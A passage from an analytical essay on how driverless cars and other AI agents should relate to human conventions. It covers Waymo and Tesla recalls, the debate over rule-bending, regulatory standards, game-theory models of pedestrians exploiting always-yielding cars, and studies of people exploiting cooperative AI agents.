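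The second November recall concerned junctions where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. Someone told to wait will normally keep waiting when a lorry hides the officer, because the instruction still holds, but the car apparently needed to keep seeing the signal to keep obeying it.

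The law requires a car to obey an officer over a traffic light, so whether a car should break rules on its own judgement is a separate question. To obey the officer, the car has to notice that someone with authority has replaced the usual rule, then work out what the new rule is and how long it lasts.

The closed lanes are a weaker example because cones and closure signs are standard signals, and a car that drives past them has failed to follow a fixed rule. Claims Journal reports that federal investigators are examining Waymo's cars for passing stopped school buses with flashing red lights, mostly after a software update that was supposed to prevent it. Those lights are also a standard signal, and neither case involved people improvising. Waymo's troubles in 2026 are therefore partly a failure to interpret people and partly a failure to recognise or obey ordinary signals, and a more human-like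 driving style would not necessarily fix either.

Copying human drivers might not have prevented the incident on Interstate 280. Traffic breaks are rare, so a program that learned only from recorded driving would have few examples to imitate, like the Hanabi clones in unfamiliar positions. Hogan had no example to copy either, so he asked himself what the officer was trying to do. A car could recognise a traffic break through a similar inference, then respond like a machine by staying behind the patrol car every time until it pulls off.

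Unlike human drivers, the cars also all run similar software, so they can make the same mistake. When one person misreads a closure, the drivers behind may well read it correctly. But three Waymos entered the same closure on Route 101, and the review that led to the earlier recall included five incidents from a single day in April. Identical agents in the commuting experiment similarly all chose the same road, but here the shared mistake put road workers at risk.

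Because the cars share software, a successful correction also spreads quickly. Waymo finished updating its cars for junctions where someone directs traffic by hand on November 6, two weeks before it announced the recall. At the end of November, when its recalls covered 4,488 cars, it had no such fix for closed lanes and was keeping the cars off freeways. Before they can return to freeways in California, Waymo has to show that they reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

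## Should a driverless car bend the rules as people do?

Waymo's cars got into trouble on freeways by breaking rules that nearly every driver keeps. But drivers routinely break some rules, such as speed limits and the requirement to stop completely at stop signs. A company has to decide whether its cars should break them too.

### Two styles of driving on one road

In 2018, the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued that the two styles of driving are dangerous together. Their argument has four steps:

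1. Automated cars optimise. Engineers program them to travel as safely and efficiently as possible, and to follow traffic rules strictly in most situations.
2. People drive just well enough to get where they are going. They speed, follow too closely and bend rules.
3. Each misreads the other. Software has to judge people from outward signs such as speed and position, and engineers don't fully know which signs indicate safe behaviour. People expect a car to move as a human driver would, and they can't settle a doubt with a wave or a glance.
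4. Crashes therefore become more likely when the two mix.

The claim about strictness was already doubtful, since Google had programmed its cars to exceed the speed limit where that was safer. The conclusion is harder to test. Waymo's low rate of injury crashes doesn't refute it, because automated cars could be safer than people and still crash more often than they would if everyone drove in the same style.

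Nyholm and Smids discussed three remedies: make the cars drive more like people, keep a person involved in the driving, or make people drive more like the cars. They thought the debate had focused too much on the first. One consultant to a Dutch ministry, for example, had called for "naughty software" that breaks rules where many people do. Nyholm and Smids replied that neither people nor cars should copy the other's immoral or illegal behavior. They ruled out speeding because, they argued, it raises risks well above the level that citizens have accepted through their laws.

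They also warned against giving a person tasks that most people couldn't manage, such as taking over a moment before a crash. In a driverless taxi, the person who helps has to work remotely. California now sets standards for these staff and requires companies to answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds. A response in that time can help clear a blocked street, but it is far too slow to settle who goes first at a junction.

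### Treating the law as a cost

Two years earlier, the engineers Christian Gerdes and Sarah Thornton had argued that driverless cars should treat traffic rules flexibly. They observed that people weigh the rules against convenience and the chance of a ticket, and expect other drivers to do the same. Cars that treated every rule as absolute would slow the traffic around them, and the public might not accept such cars.

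In the software that chooses a car's path, engineers can write a rule as a constraint, which the car must obey whenever it can, or as a cost, which it weighs against other costs such as delay. Gerdes and Thornton proposed constraints against hitting, in order of priority, pedestrians and cyclists, other vehicles, and objects. They suggested treating the rules of the road as costs.

Suppose a van blocks the lane. The car's software assigns a penalty of 1 point to each second of waiting and 30 points to crossing the solid line when nothing is coming. If it predicts that the van will leave in 20 seconds, the car waits. If it predicts that the van will stay for five minutes, the penalty for waiting would be 300 points, so the car goes round. If the software treated the line as a constraint instead, the car would wait as long as the van did, and the drivers behind would have to pass both vehicles.

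The difficulty is that a company would choose the 30, which determines how much delay excuses an offence, for its whole fleet. Suppose the police notice one rolling stop in 10,000. A driver who rolls through five stop signs a day can expect a ticket about every five and a half years. If 4,000 automated cars each rolled through 100 signs a day, the police would notice 40 offences daily. Legislators may tolerate a habit in individual drivers but not want a company to make it standard.

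Gerdes later took a stricter view. He contributed to *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022), which argues that a car has no legal defence for breaking an explicit rule just because people commonly break it. The paper would allow a car to break a rule only to prevent or lessen an imminent collision, when no lawful action would work and the manoeuvre doesn't endanger someone else. This exception follows the legal defence of necessity. In a case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, a California judge wrote that nobody should have to bleed to death to obey the Vehicle Code.

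Where a rule uses words that call for judgement, such as "practicable", D'Amato and colleagues would let the car use that leeway to keep traffic moving, as long as the risk is reasonable. If an explicit rule seems pointless, they want the company to raise it with regulators. They also point out that obedient cars give lawmakers more control, since a new speed limit would change how these cars drive, whereas people may ignore it.

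This is close to what Nyholm and Smids wanted. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much leeway particular rules contain.

### Four habits

Crossing a solid line to pass a stopped van helps everyone stuck behind it but puts oncoming drivers, and anyone stepping out from behind the van, at risk. The law often allows this. The Uniform Vehicle Code, a model for state laws in the US, requires drivers to stay in their lane only "as nearly as practicable". D'Amato and colleagues add that where a code lets drivers cross the line to avoid an obstruction, a car may treat a double-parked vehicle as one. A Texas court has held that leaving the lane is not an offence when doing so is a prudent way to avoid a fallen branch or a stray cyclist.

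So a car that can never cross the line may be following a stricter rule than the one legislators wrote. To cross safely, though, the car needs to see far enough ahead. If passing the van takes 30 metres at 5 metres per second, the car is in the other lane for six seconds. An oncoming car at 50 km/h covers 83 metres in that time, so the passing car needs at least 113 metres of clear road in view, plus a margin. A human driver might guess the distance, but software can measure it and keep the car behind the van if the view is too short.

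**Matching traffic above the speed limit.** Suppose the limit is 65 mph and everyone else is doing 75. If there are 20 other cars per mile heading the same way, about 200 will overtake a car that keeps to the limit every hour. Matching their speed would avoid that overtaking and some of the frustration that leads to risky manoeuvres. It would also save the passengers 74 seconds over ten miles. But a car at 75 mph carries a third more energy into a crash, and people who never agreed to the extra speed share that risk.

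An absolute speed limit applies even to a driver who is keeping up with traffic. Stanford HAI's interview *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* rejects "naturalistic driving", the idea that automated cars should speed if people do, because it has no legal basis. A car can stay within the limit and reduce conflict with faster traffic by keeping to the slow lane.

**Rolling through a stop sign.** In October 2020, Tesla gave some drivers testing its Full Self-Driving software an optional "rolling stop" feature. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the feature let the car roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph. It did this only when the car detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, the car had a good view, and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

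After two meetings with the regulator in January 2022, Tesla agreed to recall 53,822 cars and disable the feature. It knew of no crashes or injuries. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022).

The conditions made the feature more careful than many drivers, but they also removed most of the reason for having it. If a car rolls through only when it detects nobody moving nearby, rolling doesn't make it easier for other people to read. Braking gently from 5.6 mph and speeding up again takes little more than a second, plus any pause, so passengers save only a second or two. The risk falls on any pedestrian the sensors have missed. A full stop gives the car another chance to notice that person, and the stop-sign rule requires one even when the junction is clear.

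The recall was formally Tesla's decision, not a court ruling on rolling stops. But the regulator kept objecting to this kind of driving. Fortune's *Tesla recalls all 362,758 vehicles with Full Self-Driving Beta* (2023) reports a much larger recall a year later, partly because the cars still sometimes failed to stop completely and didn't always obey speed limits.

**Edging into a junction.** After making the stop the law requires, a driverless car can creep forward to see better or to show that it is about to go. This helps its passengers and the waiting drivers. Pedestrians and cyclists bear most of the risk, especially if the car creeps onto a crossing.

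Creeping is easy to abandon, because a car moving at 1 metre per second can stop within about half a metre if it reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes gently. Creeping is also usually lawful, as long as the car has already made its stop and still gives way to anyone with priority. The Uniform Vehicle Code bans stopping in a junction or on a crossing, but allows it when necessary to avoid conflict with other traffic. Google's engineers could therefore make their cars creep without programming them to break the law.

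### What regulators ask for

Britain has chosen a human standard for driverless cars. The Automated Vehicles Act, in its section *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires principles designed to make automated cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". In the consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), the government published a draft of these principles and said this standard is higher than the average driver's, because the average includes people who are distracted or drunk.

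Under the draft's first principle, cars should obey traffic law and the Highway Code. Under its fifth, they should behave predictably, in a way that other road users understand. These principles could conflict on a road where everyone speeds. The tenth suggests that the law should come first, because it limits any human data used to judge a car's safety to drivers who are sober, attentive and "follow traffic rules". A company that copied all drivers would also be copying people whom this principle excludes.

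The Act counts a car as travelling legally if the risk that it will commit a traffic offence is acceptably low. That allows for an occasional error, but hardly for software that speeds on purpose. The scheme isn't operating yet. The UK government said in its *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* that it planned the necessary secondary legislation by the second half of 2027.

The United Nations has settled on nearly the same standard. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that a UN forum had approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) says that manufacturers must show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and that the system must comply with traffic laws. The rules leave much to judgement.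 Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft technical regulation says a car's driving "shall not cause a collision" but sets no numerical targets for performance.

These rules come in two forms, and neither automatically applies everywhere. One is a UN regulation under a 1958 agreement. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on July 30 that they have six months to object, so the regulation can't take effect before the end of January 2027. It fails only if more than a fifth of them object. The other is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement to which the United States belongs. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country has to decide through its own process whether to adopt it.

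California police can already send a company a "Notice of AV Noncompliance" when one of its driverless cars commits a moving violation, under rules announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* reports that the rules take effect on July 1 and that a company can lose its permit for repeated or severe violations. The company must also forward each notice to the DMV. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance* (2026) sets deadlines of 72 or 24 hours and warns that missing them can also put a permit at risk.

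A company that programs its cars to bend rules risks restrictions on its whole fleet, because all its notices go to one department, which can see a pattern across them that would be harder to spot in tickets given to separate human drivers. The system depends on officers noticing violations, so they may still miss rare or brief ones.

All these standards use "human" to mean a good driver who keeps the rules, and typical driving would often fall short of them.

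### Making people drive more like machines

If speeding causes much of the mismatch, regulators can also slow human drivers down. Nyholm and Smids suggested speed limiters in ordinary cars, and locks that stop drunk drivers from starting the engine. In the earlier motorway example, if limiters slowed the surrounding traffic from 75 to 67 mph, the number of cars overtaking a law-abiding one would fall from 200 an hour to 40.

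Slower traffic would also save lives. Under Nilsson's power model, a common rule of thumb in road safety, fatal crashes vary with the fourth power of average speed, so a 5% cut in speed would reduce them by about 19% (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81).

How much a speed limiter slows people depends on whether they can override it. Lai and Carsten analysed British trials from 2004 to 2006 of a limiter that drivers could override. It reduced excessive speeding and made speeds more even, which is what an automated car in the same traffic needs. But drivers tended to override it on the roads where it was most needed, and those whose safety would have improved most were more likely to override it. The European Union has required speed assistance in all new cars since July 2024, but drivers can override that too, so it may have only a modest effect on the fastest drivers.

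A speed limiter with no override would work better on these drivers, but one Canadian lorry driver argued in court that a compulsory limiter violated his fundamental freedoms. Nyholm and Smids answer that nobody has a legal or moral freedom to expose others to greatly increased risk, so the limiter removes only the physical ability to do it. Another objection is that dignity includes choosing to obey the law rather than having a machine enforce it. They reply that safety matters more on the road, and that drivers would still have plenty of other rules to obey by choice.

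The reply is persuasive about routine speeding but less so about emergencies. D'Amato and colleagues would let an automated car exceed the limit to avoid a collision, and it would be odd to stop a human driver from doing the same. A speed limiter that drivers can override by pressing hard on the accelerator would allow this. Recording each override would make habitual speeding easy to detect, but it would also reduce drivers' privacy.

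This remedy suits drivers better than pedestrians. Researchers have explored wearable devices that warn pedestrians about traffic, but making these devices compulsory would burden people who never chose to have automated cars on their streets. A European Commission expert group has said that the cars should adapt to vulnerable road users, rather than the other way round.

### Whose customs should a fleet follow?

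Even a company that wants its cars to fit in has to decide which place's customs they should follow. In Pittsburgh, drivers turning left often go the moment the light turns green, and oncoming drivers let them, although the law gives the oncoming traffic priority. Elsewhere, a car that did this could turn into someone's path.

Even in Pittsburgh, an automated car has reason not to make the early turn. If 19 in 20 oncoming drivers wait, a car that relies on them to do so will meet one who doesn't once in every 20 attempts, on average. But the car should still expect other people to turn early and be ready to let them, which delays it by only a couple of seconds. As in Hanabi, predicting what people will do is useful even where copying them is a bad idea.

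Official proposals mostly start from local law. GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulations, summarises a Chinese proposal that automated cars follow the traffic rules of the country they are in, as human drivers must. The proposal includes 398 criteria for testing whether they do. Under Britain's tenth principle, human data should come from comparable places. Laws differ between places, as customs do, but a company can look up the laws and change its software at the border, and the people affected can ask their representatives to change the laws.

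Custom still matters where the law leaves a choice, such as how far to creep forward at a junction or how large a gap in traffic to wait for before pulling out. A company could measure what local drivers do and stay within the range that careful drivers accept. But driving records mostly show what drivers want. They won't show that residents would like cars to go slower, or that an older pedestrian no longer crosses the street there.

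Lewis's account of convention helps decide which human habits a car should copy. Drivers keep right because others do, but a driver in a hurry would roll through a stop sign even if nobody else did. Rolling through doesn't help drivers coordinate, so a car has no need to do it. Edging forward works as a signal because other drivers know what it means, and it does little harm if someone misreads it. Cars should copy lawful signals like that, and should pass a stopped van where the rules and the view allow.

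Speed is the hardest case, because drivers choose their speed partly to match the traffic. But they could match each other equally well at a lower speed, and crashes would do less harm. If a limit is too low, the company can argue for a higher one, and its cars can adopt it the day it becomes law.

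## Does being predictable make an agent easy to exploit?

Exploiting an agent means gaining at its expense by relying on how it will respond. Anyone who knows that a driverless car will always give way can do this. Google's engineers worried about it when their early cars yielded to everyone, and a simple game shows when that worry is justified.

### The crossing game

A pedestrian stands at the kerb as a car approaches. If she steps out and the car stops, she saves some time, worth 10 points to her. If it doesn't stop, she loses 10,000. If she waits, she gains and loses nothing. Let *q* be the probability that the car won't stop. Stepping out is then worth

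10(1 − *q*) − 10,000*q*

This is positive when *q* is below 10/10,010, or about 0.1%. In general, the threshold is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss.

With a human driver, she might reasonably put *q* above one in a thousand, because some drivers are drunk or looking at their phones. Adam Millard-Ball's *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) uses game theory to analyse what changes when the driver is a machine. His summary of the work, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), explains that pedestrians today usually yield to cars even when they have the right of way, because they can't rule out a careless driver. Human drivers' unreliability therefore protects them from exploitation. A driverless car that is never drunk or distracted, and has enough room to brake, lacks that protection. Pedestrians who know this will always step out and make it stop,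 because they are always better off doing so.

If someone steps out every ten seconds and takes eight seconds to cross, a car that always yields has only two seconds in every ten to move. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. Millard-Ball expected driverless cars to exploit one another too, by cutting in front of cars that could be relied on to brake.

Some of this is not a problem. Where the law gives pedestrians priority, a car that has to stop for them is only doing what human drivers should already have been doing. Millard-Ball described how planners could either keep traffic moving by removing crossings, putting up fences and penalising jaywalkers, or reserve city centres for pedestrians and have cars drop passengers at the edge.

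### Threatening not to stop

If pedestrians exploit cars that are certain to stop, a car could be made a little less certain to stop. In *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018) worked out how an ideal player would do this. Their model, Sequential Chicken, is named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

In the model, a car and a pedestrian approach the point where their paths cross. On each turn, both choose at the same time whether to move two squares or yield by moving one. Yielding loses time, but if neither yields, they collide. As they get closer, each one's probability of yielding on a given turn rises towards one half. Once one yields and the other doesn't, the other goes first. This almost always happens before they meet, but the chance that neither yields never quite reaches zero. Fox and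 colleagues concluded that when the players can signal only through their positions, the best strategies must include some chance of a collision.

In the crossing game, a company could apply this by programming its cars to ignore one in 900 people who step out, just above the threshold. A pedestrian who knew the figure and trusted her arithmetic would wait, but children don't do this arithmetic, and some adults won't have seen the car. If people still stepped out in front of the fleet 10,000 times a day, it would hit about 11 of them daily.

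Camara and Fox, who created the model, don't recommend this. In *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (2022), they call deliberate collisions unethical and point out that the law might treat a death that engineers programmed in advance as murder. They suggest replacing rare, terrible harms with frequent, minor ones. A car might sound its horn, spray water at someone who deliberately blocks it, or come close enough to make an assertive pedestrian uncomfortable. They acknowledge that even these measures raise legal doubts, since engineers have almost no precedent for designing a system to make members of the public worse off.

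In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) ran the first test of Sequential Chicken with a real vehicle. Each of 27 people made 20 crossings in front of a small self-driving car, which used the model to decide when to slow down. For safety, the car moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and participants had to take small steps to match its speed. A researcher on board could cut the power at any time.

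People became more likely to yield as they got closer to the car, much as the model predicted. When the two were on course to collide, the pedestrian went first 57% of the time and the car 43%. But the researcher moved the car's starting point after each crossing to keep the contests close, so these figures do not show how often such a car would go first on a real street. The researcher also did not compare it with a car that always yields.

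The model fitted the pedestrians' behaviour best if they considered a collision or near miss only as bad as losing three seconds. By the formula above, a pedestrian with those preferences who could save one second by going first should wait only if the car presses ahead more than a quarter of the time. People would obviously give up more than three seconds to avoid being run over, so Soni and Fox suggest that participants were avoiding the discomfort of a near miss, or that they trusted the researcher to stop the car. The researcher had to make three emergency stops, and each time the pedestrian admitted to testing the safety system on purpose. They said they would have been less aggressive without it. Even in this slow, artificial contest, some people took advantage of a guaranteed stop.

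### Small costs that always follow

A car can stop every time without being easy to exploit, as long as the penalty for stepping out in front of it exceeds the gain. Suppose that anyone who forces a car to stop when the car has priority always loses 11 points, as a fine or in lost time. A pedestrian gains only 10 points by crossing early, so she does better to wait. If she misjudges, the car still stops, so nobody gets hurt.

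The cost does not have to follow every time, but the smaller it is, the more reliable it has to be.

| What follows from stepping out | Size of the loss | How often it must happen to cancel a gain of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The car hits the pedestrian | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| A large fine | 200 | 5% |
| A small fine | 20 | 50% |
| A very small cost | 11 | 91% |

The always-yielding car is exploitable because it predictably concedes. It would be just as predictable, but less exploitable, if taking advantage of it always brought a small penalty. The penalty works better when people can predict it, because one they don't expect can't influence what they do.

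It is harder to decide who should deter people from exploiting a driverless car. The car has no authority to fine anyone. Police and fences can deter people, but a fence also lengthens the walk of those who would have waited anyway. If the car intimidated people, it would most affect those who are frail or easily frightened, and they may have had right of way. Fines seem better suited to drivers who cut in, since their cars have number plates and the driverless car's cameras could supply the evidence. But regular reports from thousands of cars would also put everyone else on the road under surveillance.

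A car can also yield less often without punishing anyone. It could keep its speed while someone without priority stands near the kerb, and brake only when that person starts to step out. Pedestrians could then no longer make the car brake just by looking as though they might cross, though a determined one could still do so by stepping out. Waiting to brake is safe only if the car is going slowly enough to stop in time.

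### What people do to robotaxis

People take advantage of driverless cars on real streets, though this does not seem to be the usual response. For *It's just another car driving* (2025), Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues interviewed 52 people who regularly met such cars in US cities. Some described people cutting the cars off, slowing them down or crossing recklessly in front of them. More often, people were extra cautious, let the cars pass, or waved and stared.

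A rider quoted in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) complained that the car would not compete for a lane while "other cars dare to cut in front of it", which made it brake hard repeatedly. Yielding to other drivers made the ride slower and less comfortable for the people inside.

Passengers could face worse than a rough ride. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reported on a passenger left helpless and in danger while people vandalised a Waymo. A frightened human driver might edge past people blocking the way, but a car that never moves towards a person would have to stay where it was, along with anyone inside.

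Exploitation may not be more common partly because people don't fully trust the cars. The pedestrian in the crossing game acts on her own estimate of *q*, whatever the true figure is. If she thinks there is a one in 500 chance that the car hasn't seen her, she should wait. *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* reports a survey in Wuhan, a Chinese city with driverless taxis, in which 80% of 417 road users said they would feel safer if a human, rather than the automated system, handled an emergency.

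Some of that doubt is justified. Ionescu (2024), in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*, describes how the journalist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymos driving past as he tried to use a marked crossing in San Francisco. A car that doesn't yield at a crossing might still brake for someone directly ahead, but a person at the kerb may not want to risk it. If distrust is keeping people from exploiting the cars, they could start to do so more often as the cars improve and people get used to them.

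Interviews and complaints show that people cut off driverless cars, and sometimes why, but none of these sources shows how often this happens compared with human-driven cars. To measure the difference, researchers would have to count how often other drivers force each kind of car to brake on the same roads.

### Answering in kind

An agent that meets the same people repeatedly can also protect itself by basing its next move on their last one. The standard example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 70 points each, and if both defect, they get 30 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 100 and the other gets nothing.

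The table compares two agents over ten rounds. One always cooperates, and the other plays tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying what the person did in the previous round. Each cell shows the person's total, then the agent's.

| What the person does | Against an agent that always cooperates | Against tit for tat |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 700, 700 | 700, 700 |
| Always defects | 1,000, 0 | 370, 270 |
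| Defects once, in round five | 730, 630 | 660, 660 |
| Defects only in round ten | 730, 630 | 730, 630 |

Both agents are equally predictable, since anyone could learn their rules in a few rounds, but only the first is worth exploiting all the time. A player who defects once against tit for tat gains 30 points immediately and loses 70 in the next round, so the loss works like the certain fine at the crossing.

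Tit for tat fails in the last round, when there is no next round in which to respond. If the number of rounds is uncertain, the best strategy depends on the probability *d* that another round will follow. Against tit for tat, someone who always cooperates can expect 70/(1 − *d*) points, while someone who always defects can expect 100 + 30*d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperation is at least as good when *d* is at least 3/7, or about 43%. Conditional cooperation therefore suits colleagues and regular suppliers better than strangers at a junction, who may never meet the same car again. A fleet could in principle recognise someone who had exploited one of its cars before, but the company would have to keep records on pedestrians.

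Tit for tat also works badly when agents make mistakes. If two such agents play each other and one misreads a cooperative move as a defection, they take turns defecting and average 50 points a round instead of 70. The usual remedy is to forgive some defections. If the agent forgives with probability *f*, a person who defects once gains 30 points but loses an expected 70(1 − *f*) in the next round. The loss is larger than the gain as long as *f* is below 4/7, so the agent can forgive just over half of all defections without making them worthwhile.

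In a group, whether a person gains by exploiting predictable agents can depend on how many agents contribute. *The art of compensation* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos et al., 2024) models teams that lose everything with some probability unless enough members contribute. Suppose six players have 10 points each, contributing takes 4, and there is a 90% chance that everyone loses what they have left unless at least three contribute. If three agents always contribute, a person keeps 6 points by contributing and 10 by not contributing. If only two agents contribute and no other person does, a person keeps 6 points by contributing but can expect only 1 by not contributing.

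Their simulated players adapted by copying whoever was doing well. When the risk was high, the players contributed much less if the agents were reliable and more if the agents were unreliable. When the risk was low, adding agents made groups more successful without changing how much the players contributed. In the first example, the team avoids disaster either way, so free-riding harms only whoever pays for the agents. Terrucha and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which groups of three people and three agents succeeded no more often than groups of six people, but the people in the mixed groups earned more on average.

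### Why people exploit cooperative machines

The games so far assume that people choose whatever earns them the most. Most people are not that ruthless with one another, but they may be more ruthless with machines. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) compared 600 people in Japan with 604 Americans from a 2021 study by some of the same researchers. Each participant played one game once, for money, and knew whether their partner was a person or an AI.

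Some played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. Others played a trust game, in which the first player can stop at once, leaving both with 30 points, or hand the decision to the second player. The second player can then share, so that both get 70, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. The second player knows that the first has cooperated, so they can exploit that without risk.

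| | US, human partner | US, AI partner | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second players who shared in the trust game | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Players who cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |
| Players who expected cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 59% | 51% | 48% | 45% |

Fear of betrayal does not explain why Americans exploited the AI. In the trust game, the AI had already cooperated when they chose, and most still took the 100. In the prisoner's dilemma, among Americans who expected their partner to cooperate, 71% cooperated with a person and 54% with an AI.

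An AI playing first in the trust game gains on average from handing over the decision only if more than about 43% (30/70) of second players share. An AI that always trusted people would average 24 points at the American rate, less than the 30 it could have kept, and 39 at the Japanese rate.

Karpus and colleagues describe this kind of exploitation as absent in Japan, but their data suggest only that it is weaker there than in the US. Among Japanese players who knew or expected that their partner would cooperate, 61% cooperated with an AI and 69% with a person across the two games. The study had a 23% chance of detecting a gap of that size. The evidence that the gap was smaller than in the US is fairly good for the trust game but inconclusive for the prisoner's dilemma.

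Guilt may explain the difference. On a scale from 0 to 6, American players who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 0.7 on average, compared with 1.5 for those who had exploited a person. Japanese players averaged 2.5 after exploiting an AI, and about the same after exploiting a person. This is only a correlation, and the researchers did not test why the two groups felt differently.

The AI's points also went to nobody, so taking them left no person worse off. Karpus and colleagues cite research in which people shared more with a computer when its earnings went to a human. A driver who cuts off a robotaxi carrying a passenger does delay someone. Reminding people of that may reduce exploitation without making the car seem human, though the passenger may not want the attention.

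### What made fair agents different

The AI in these games could not talk. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that could. The machine penalty is the drop in cooperation when people know their partner is a machine. The researchers had 1,152 students in three Chinese cities play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round. Each partner sent two messages before each choice. Some students played with other students and the rest with agents running on GPT-4, an OpenAI model that was already old when the paper was published.

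Wang and colleagues gave each agent one of three characters. Selfish agents tried only to raise their own score, and cooperative ones tried to help their partner. Fair agents gave their own interest slightly more weight than the common interest. None had instructions to make, keep or break promises.

Among students who knew what they were playing with, only the fair agents drew as much cooperation as human partners did. Cooperation was about half a standard deviation lower with the cooperative agents, and about one standard deviation lower with the selfish ones. The pattern was the same when students did not know whether their partner was a machine. (Whether people should know is a question for the next section.)

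Students cooperated as much with fair agents as with one another, but they treated the two differently. They agreed to cooperate with the agents more often, and they also broke those agreements more often.

The experiment can't establish which feature of the fair agents mattered, but it shows that good writing and a pleasant manner were not enough. Students rated the cooperative agents' messages even more highly than the fair agents', and they found both kinds of agent more likeable and trustworthy than human partners.

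One difference is that the fair agents sometimes broke their promises. When Wang and colleagues pooled all three kinds of agent, students cooperated more with agents that occasionally broke promises than with those that never or often did. But the agents' characters largely determined how often they broke promises, so this pattern mostly reflects a comparison of the same three groups. Any other trait on which the fair agents fell between the other two would produce a similar pattern.

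A more plausible explanation is that the fair agents cooperated only conditionally. People who examined the agents' written reasoning found that fair agents mostly broke agreements to avoid risk or an unequal result, whereas selfish agents broke them for gain. Wang and colleagues suggest that students recognised a familiar human attitude, being willing to cooperate but not to be taken for granted. However, the students could see only the agents' messages and choices, not their reasoning.

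Fear of retaliation does not explain the result well. Students knew they would have a new partner in every round, and defecting always paid more within a round. Those who cooperated were giving up money, so the payoff calculation that makes tit for tat work does not apply.

Expectations about other people may have mattered more. Students who played with fair agents gave the highest estimates of how much other participants cooperated, and these estimates were the best predictor of whether a student cooperated. With cooperative agents, the estimates were split, as if some students thought it was normal to return the favour and others thought it was normal to take advantage. But the researchers asked for the estimates after the game, and people who had cooperated may have assumed that others did too.

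To separate these explanations, researchers could test two agents that send the same messages and defect equally often. One would defect only when its partner seemed likely to defect, and the other would defect at random. If people cooperated more with the first, conditional cooperation would be the likely cause. Until researchers run this test, designers have no good reason to build agents that break promises. An agent that says "I'll cooperate if you do" doesn't break its promise by defecting when its partner does.

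### Human weaknesses that others can use

Making an agent more human in other ways could make it easier to exploit. The fair agents' dislike of unequal results, for example, came from a description of human values. Wang and colleagues mention that Walmart uses AI agents to negotiate with its suppliers. If such an agent disliked unequal results as much as the fair agents did, a supplier could get a better price by pretending to lose money on the deal.

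Habits copied from people carry a similar risk. Suppose a seller's agent has learned from records of human bargaining to split the difference between its asking price and the buyer's first offer. If it asks for 100, a buyer who opens at 80 pays 90, while one who opens at 40 pays 70. The buyer can get a lower price just by opening lower, without a better argument.

Matching the buyer's concessions would not help here. If the agent lowers its price by one point each time the buyer raises an offer by one, a buyer who opens at 40 still meets it at 70. Tit for tat works in the prisoner's dilemma because each move helps or hurts the other player, but a buyer loses little by making an absurdly low first offer. The seller's agent needs a reference price that the buyer can't influence, such as what other customers recently paid for the same goods. It can then refuse any offer too far below that price,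 and say so at the start.

People have these weaknesses too, but a buyer who finds one in a human seller learns only about that person. Copies of an agent share its weaknesses, so a trick that works on one will probably work on all of them, and buyers can tell one another about it. In chess, Hamade and colleagues' programs have already exploited Maia's human-like mistakes by setting traps for it.

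## Should an agent that behaves like a person be marked as a machine?

Buyers who find a trick that works on a seller's agent can share it only if they know which sellers are agents. Disclosure means telling people, directly or with a visible mark, that they are dealing with a machine. Designers can choose whether to disclose an agent separately from whether it acts like a person or a machine, which gives four combinations.

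| | Disclosed | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like conduct | A taxi with nobody at the wheel that creeps forward at a stop sign | A program in a group chat that makes small slips and calls itself Kevin |
| Machine-like conduct | A phone line that introduces itself as automated and always asks the same questions in the same order | A trading program that buys and sells anonymously by one fixed rule |

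An agent can follow human conventions even when people know it is a machine. When a driverless taxi creeps forward, other drivers can see that nobody is driving, yet they understand the movement as they would a human driver's. A Hanabi hint also keeps its conventional meaning when a program gives it. But disclosure can harm cooperation if people treat the agent worse once they know what it is, and experiments have produced conflicting results on how often that happens.

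### Cooperation before and after disclosure

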